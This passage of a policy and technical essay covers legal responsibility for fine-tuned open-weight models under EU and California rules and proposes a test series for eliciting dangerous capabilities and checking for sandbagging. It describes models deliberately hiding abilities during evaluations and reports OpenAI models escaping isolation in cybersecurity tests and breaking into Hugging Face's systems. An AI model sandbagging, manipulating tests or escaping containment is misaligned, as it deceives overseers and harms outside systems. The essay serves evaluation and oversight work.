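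Dividing responsibility by what each party could foresee and control gives a more consistent answer. The start-up knew what was in its data, could have tested its model with the refusals removed, and could have kept the weights private, so it should bear much of the responsibility in either version of the story. OpenAI could not have known about this particular company, but it released gpt-oss for others to customise, so it could expect some of them to retrain the model and publish the results. A threat model for open weights should therefore include what an amateur could do with the versions that well-funded companies are likely to release.

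European law handles the case poorly. The start-up used less than half of the 700,000 hours that would indicate a significant change. If four companies in turn each added 200,000 hours, the total would be 800,000, but none would have reached the threshold alone. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave unclear whether successive changes by even a single modifier are added together, and recommends that companies keep a running total.

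The start-up might also become a provider by marketing the modified model under its own name or trademark. Orrick reads the EU's general guidance on product rules this way, and Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But even then the start-up might not have to test for dangerous abilities. On the estimate above, gpt-oss and the retraining together remain well below 10²⁵ operations, so the Act wouldn't presume systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk, the start-up would need at most documents and a copyright policy.

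### Derivative models in California

A California bill, SB 1047, would have made the original developer responsible for guarding against severe harm from models that others fine-tuned on a smaller scale. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model would have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm.

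If gpt-oss had been large enough for the bill to apply, OpenAI would have remained responsible for the start-up's version, which cost only $600,000 in computing. The advantage of this rule is that somebody is responsible for every version. Opponents objected that it would discourage companies from publishing weights, since they would be responsible for changes they couldn't see. The bill softened this by requiring only "reasonable care", meaning what a careful developer would have done. It didn't distinguish between latent and taught abilities. Newsom's main objection, which resembles the criticism of the European rule, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

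California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the duty to prevent harm from derivatives. Developers of frontier models must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The operation count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an existing model. The wording leaves it unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model also becomes a frontier developer.

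The new act doesn't give victims a right to sue. Someone injured with the help of the start-up's model would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, where foreseeability already matters a lot. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court held that a manufacturer isn't responsible for every misuse of its product, but that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a defect.

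## What to test and what to record

A court can judge what a developer should have foreseen only if someone kept a record of the tests. The developer needs much of the same record to decide whether to release the model, set a safety margin and look for sandbagging, so planning the tests for all four purposes at once can save work.

### Current rules on elicitation

The European Union and three developers have published rules for this testing. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The companies' policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind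 applies to its most advanced models.

| Rules | What the thresholds refer to | How hard testers should try | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | What the model can do (other measures are optional) | As hard as the relevant attackers, with fine-tuning among the suggested methods | Developers must minimise the risk |
| OpenAI | Both actors' resources and what the model can do | As hard as the attacker in the threat model, with fine-tuning if the weights will be public | No routine check, but a planned response |
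| Anthropic | Both | No set method | No set check |
| Google | Both | With suitable scaffolds, extra computing during the test and other aids | No set check, but a threshold for related abilities |

Developers who follow the Code must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. Their elicitation must be at least as good as what the attackers in each risk scenario could manage, and must match the tools and scaffolds that people will probably use with the model. Testers should get a helpful-only version of the model if one exists, relevant information about the training data, enough compute to repeat tests, and in most cases at least 20 business days.

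Developers then compare the results with risk tiers, which they must define by the model's capabilities. The Code defines elicitation as technical work to "enhance" a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range that people are likely to attain. This definition connects what an attacker can get from the model with the model's own capabilities, so an ability that fine-tuning taught the model seems to count as much as one that it revealed.

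OpenAI's approach to testing is close to the reach-only view. Its testers try to approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could extract. They use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they treat any result as a lower bound. The High threshold for biology also specifies an actor, a "novice" with a basic technical background, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, by contrast, describes what the model can do by itself. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still researching. If a model sandbags, the company plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

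These rules may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing the policy. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the policy dates largely from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. In September, OpenAI still used the policy's Critical threshold to classify Astra.

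Anthropic describes potential attackers in more detail. One threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The threshold for automated research instead depends on whether the models could replace all of Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Until 2024, Anthropic had a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. It dropped the rule because such details can go out of date as research advances, and instead required testers to match the efforts expected of adversaries. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026, does not prescribe a method, but it requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports with its evaluations, results and reasoning. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that models may become able to detect and manipulate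 tests. The policy requires outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead, but it includes no specific check for sandbagging.

Google defines its critical thresholds as the minimum capabilities that a model "must possess" to cause severe harm, but its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is about how much the model helps "low to medium resourced actors". Google doesn't mention fine-tuning as a way to elicit abilities in the policy, but it does recognise that others may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers, and gives this as a reason for caution. One of its lower thresholds concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, which would also help it sandbag.

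None of these rules requires a developer to find out whether training revealed an ability or taught it. The Code comes closest, because it requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and how its scores compare across versions and test settings.

### A series of tests

A developer could get the missing information from the following series of tests. It is a synthesis of published practice, not an existing standard.

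1. Test the model as released, with its ordinary safeguards.
2. Remove its refusals and test it again.
3. Train a copy of that version on a handful of examples.
4. Train another copy on a large set of examples, as good as the best-equipped attacker in the threat model could assemble.
5. Repeat these steps on a comparison model that has similar abilities and is known not to sandbag.
6. Record where the training data came from, what each step cost and how much information the model absorbed.

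OpenAI's gpt-oss study included versions of the first, second and fourth steps. The third comes from research on sandbagging. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, supports the fifth by recommending consistent testing across models, with suitable controls and baselines. For the sixth, the tester can measure the information absorbed as excess description length.

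The tester should keep the prompts, tools and number of attempts the same throughout, because otherwise a gain might come from a better scaffold instead of the training. Failed training recipes are also worth recording, because an attacker would have to search for a working one too. The tester should save the loss on each example before the model learns from it, since recovering these figures later would require repeating the training.

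Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure and sets the danger threshold at 50% in its threat model. The figures in this example are invented. The bit counts refer to what the tested model absorbed, and each cost includes the $200 for removing refusals where that step applies.

| Step | Cost | Training data | Bits absorbed | Tested model | Comparison model |
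|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | $0 | None | None | 8% | 9% |
| Refusals removed | $200 | General requests, with no biology | Not measured | 22% | 21% |
| Eight examples | $250 | Worked answers from public sources | 4 | 41% | 26% |
| Large training set | $100,000 | 2,000 answers written by hired experts | 2,400 | 58% | 45% |

Of the $100,000, the experts' answers cost $98,000 and the computing $2,000.

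### Four ways to read the results

The developer can use these results for a release decision, a safety margin, a sandbagging check and a finding of responsibility. Each use needs only part of the series:

| Part of the series | Release decision | Safety margin | Sandbagging check | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Drop | Drop | Drop | Use |
| Refusals removed | Use | Drop | Use | Use |
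| Eight examples | Use | Use | Use | Use |
| Large training set | Use | Use | Drop | Use |
| Comparison model | Drop | Drop | Use | Drop |
| Cost and data sources | Use | Use | Use for the eight examples | Use, with dates |
| Bits absorbed | Drop | Optional | Optional | Only if origin matters |

Suppose first that the developer wants to publish the weights. A group with $100,000 could then retrain the model to reach 58%, which is above the threshold, and share it with everyone else. The developer should therefore keep the weights private or find a lasting way to reduce the ability.

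If the developer offers the model only as a service without fine-tuning, attackers can't train it, but they may get around its refusals and paste the eight worked answers into a prompt. The 41% is a reasonable first guess at the score they would achieve, and the developer should test this directly. The decision is the same whether the eight answers revealed the ability or taught it. The released model's score is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could achieve, although the developer still has to test how well the safeguards resist attack.

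The developer also needs to know what attackers could do without this model. If they can already download a rival that reaches 57% for the same money, publishing the weights adds only one percentage point over the post-AI baseline. The rival will seldom be the same model as the comparison model in the table, because attackers must be able to get the rival, and the developer must know that the comparison model is honest.

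Developers can leave the comparison model out of the release decision only when the concern is misuse. If the model being assessed will work by itself with access to important systems, the developer has to know whether it is hiding abilities, so the decision also depends on the sandbagging check.

A safety margin depends on what could push the score over the threshold later. The model is nine points short at a cost of $250, and the only known way to close the gap relies on the experts' answers. If computing became four times cheaper each year but the experts' fees stayed the same, reaching 58% would still cost about $98,125 after two years. If somebody published the answers, the cost would drop to $2,000 at once and to $125 after two years. The developer should watch for such a dataset more closely than for cheaper computing. It should also allow for the possibility that a new technique will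 close the gap without experts.

The number of bits adds little to this forecast. A model that absorbs 2,400 bits has probably learned something new from the experts, but the $98,000 cost of their answers already shows that the route depends on data.

To look for sandbagging, the developer compares the gains from the eight examples. The tested model gained 19 points and the comparison model 5, which leaves 14 points that need another explanation. The developer should first check how precise this figure is. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The comparison uses four scores, two for each model, so if their errors are independent,

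standard error of the extra gain = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n).

With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 6.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. With 50 questions, the interval would be twice as wide and would include zero. Since both models answer the same questions, a paired analysis would probably be somewhat more precise. A test set large enough for a release decision may still be too small for a sandbagging check.

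The extra 14 points don't prove concealment, because they may come from correcting the answer format or learning a trick from the eight examples. The developer should read the examples and the model's earlier mistakes before drawing a conclusion. The low figure of 4 bits is only weak reassurance, because a few bits can be enough to convey a simple trick. Training on the large set doesn't help settle the question, because it could teach the subject to an honest model.

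Responsibility becomes a question if the developer publishes the weights despite these results, another company fine-tunes the model on its own laboratory notes, and someone uses the new version to cause harm. The developer's files would show it knew that anyone with $250 could raise the score to 41% and that a well-funded group could pass the threshold, so it could hardly call that outcome a surprise. As in the Hillside example, the developer would have a better defence if the harm depended on a method found only in the other company's notes.

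The score as released matters here because Hacker and Holweg's test depends on whether the unmodified model produces the same harmful output. Dates matter too, since a dataset that appeared a year after release is weak evidence of what the developer could have foreseen. The bits would matter only if the court cared whether the ability was already in the weights. For the EU's one-third rule, the only relevant entry is the compute used in the modification.

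### Costs and shortcuts

The large training set is by far the most expensive part of the example. Training the comparison model on it too adds only about $2,000, because the experts have already written the answers. Finding a suitable comparison model and writing enough test questions are harder. Halving the 12-point margin of error on the extra gain would take about four times as many questions, or 800 in all.

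Testing can also be dangerous. In internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Every step after the first therefore needs strong isolation. The retrained copies and the experts' answers would also be valuable to a thief, so the developer has to guard or delete them.

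A developer can often skip some of this work. If the model had scored 55% with its refusals removed, the developer would have known that the model needed strong safeguards without first spending $100,000 on expert data. OpenAI acted early in this way with Astra. In August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability.

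The developer can also stop if even the best-equipped attacker's score is far below the threshold, say 25%, and the developer trusts its training methods. This shortcut works for the release decision but not for the sandbagging check.

The Code allows another shortcut when a new model resembles an older one the developer has already assessed as safe. The new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A sandbagging model could meet the benchmark condition with a falsely low score. But the Code's elicitation rules apply to these benchmarks, and carrying them out with an eight-example step would take little effort.

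### Mistakes that change the answer

Training data can contain test questions. Suppose that 40 of the 200 questions also appear, slightly reworded, among the experts' 2,000 answers. The model's score of 58% means it answered 116 questions correctly. If it answered all 40 of the repeated questions from memory, it got 76 of the other 160 right, or 47.5%. A cautious developer would still keep the weights private, but the results would no longer show that the model had crossed the 50% threshold.

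Removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch the reworded questions. It is safer to divide the source material first, so that the experts write training answers from one set of documents and test questions from another. The tester can also score any suspicious questions separately. The eight examples are less of a problem, because even if each matched one test question, memorisation alone could add at most four points.

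The comparison model can mislead if it is not well matched to the tested model. The two models in the example had almost the same score once their refusals were gone, but they may have failed for different reasons. The tested model might be newer and better at learning from any examples, in which case it would gain more even if it was honest.

The developer can check for this by giving both models eight examples each of several harmless skills that neither has a reason to hide. If the tested model also gains 12 points more than the comparison model on those skills, only 2 of the original 14 points remain unexplained. An earlier version of the tested model might be a closer match, but it could have the same tendency to underperform. Using several comparison models would reduce the chance that one bad match decides the result.

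Finally, a report that gives only the highest score leaves out most of what the tests found. Suppose a second model scores 8% as released, 57% with its refusals removed and 58% after all the training. A report of "58% with maximum elicitation" would be accurate for both models. But a hobbyist could reach a dangerous score with the second model for $200, while the only tested way to reach one with the first costs $100,000. Readers also couldn't tell that the first model had improved suspiciously fast from eight examples.

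Under the Code, the AI Office should get enough detail to see these differences. The public may not see them, because developers only have to publish a summary of their model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could publish the score and cost of each step while keeping the training data and recipes private.
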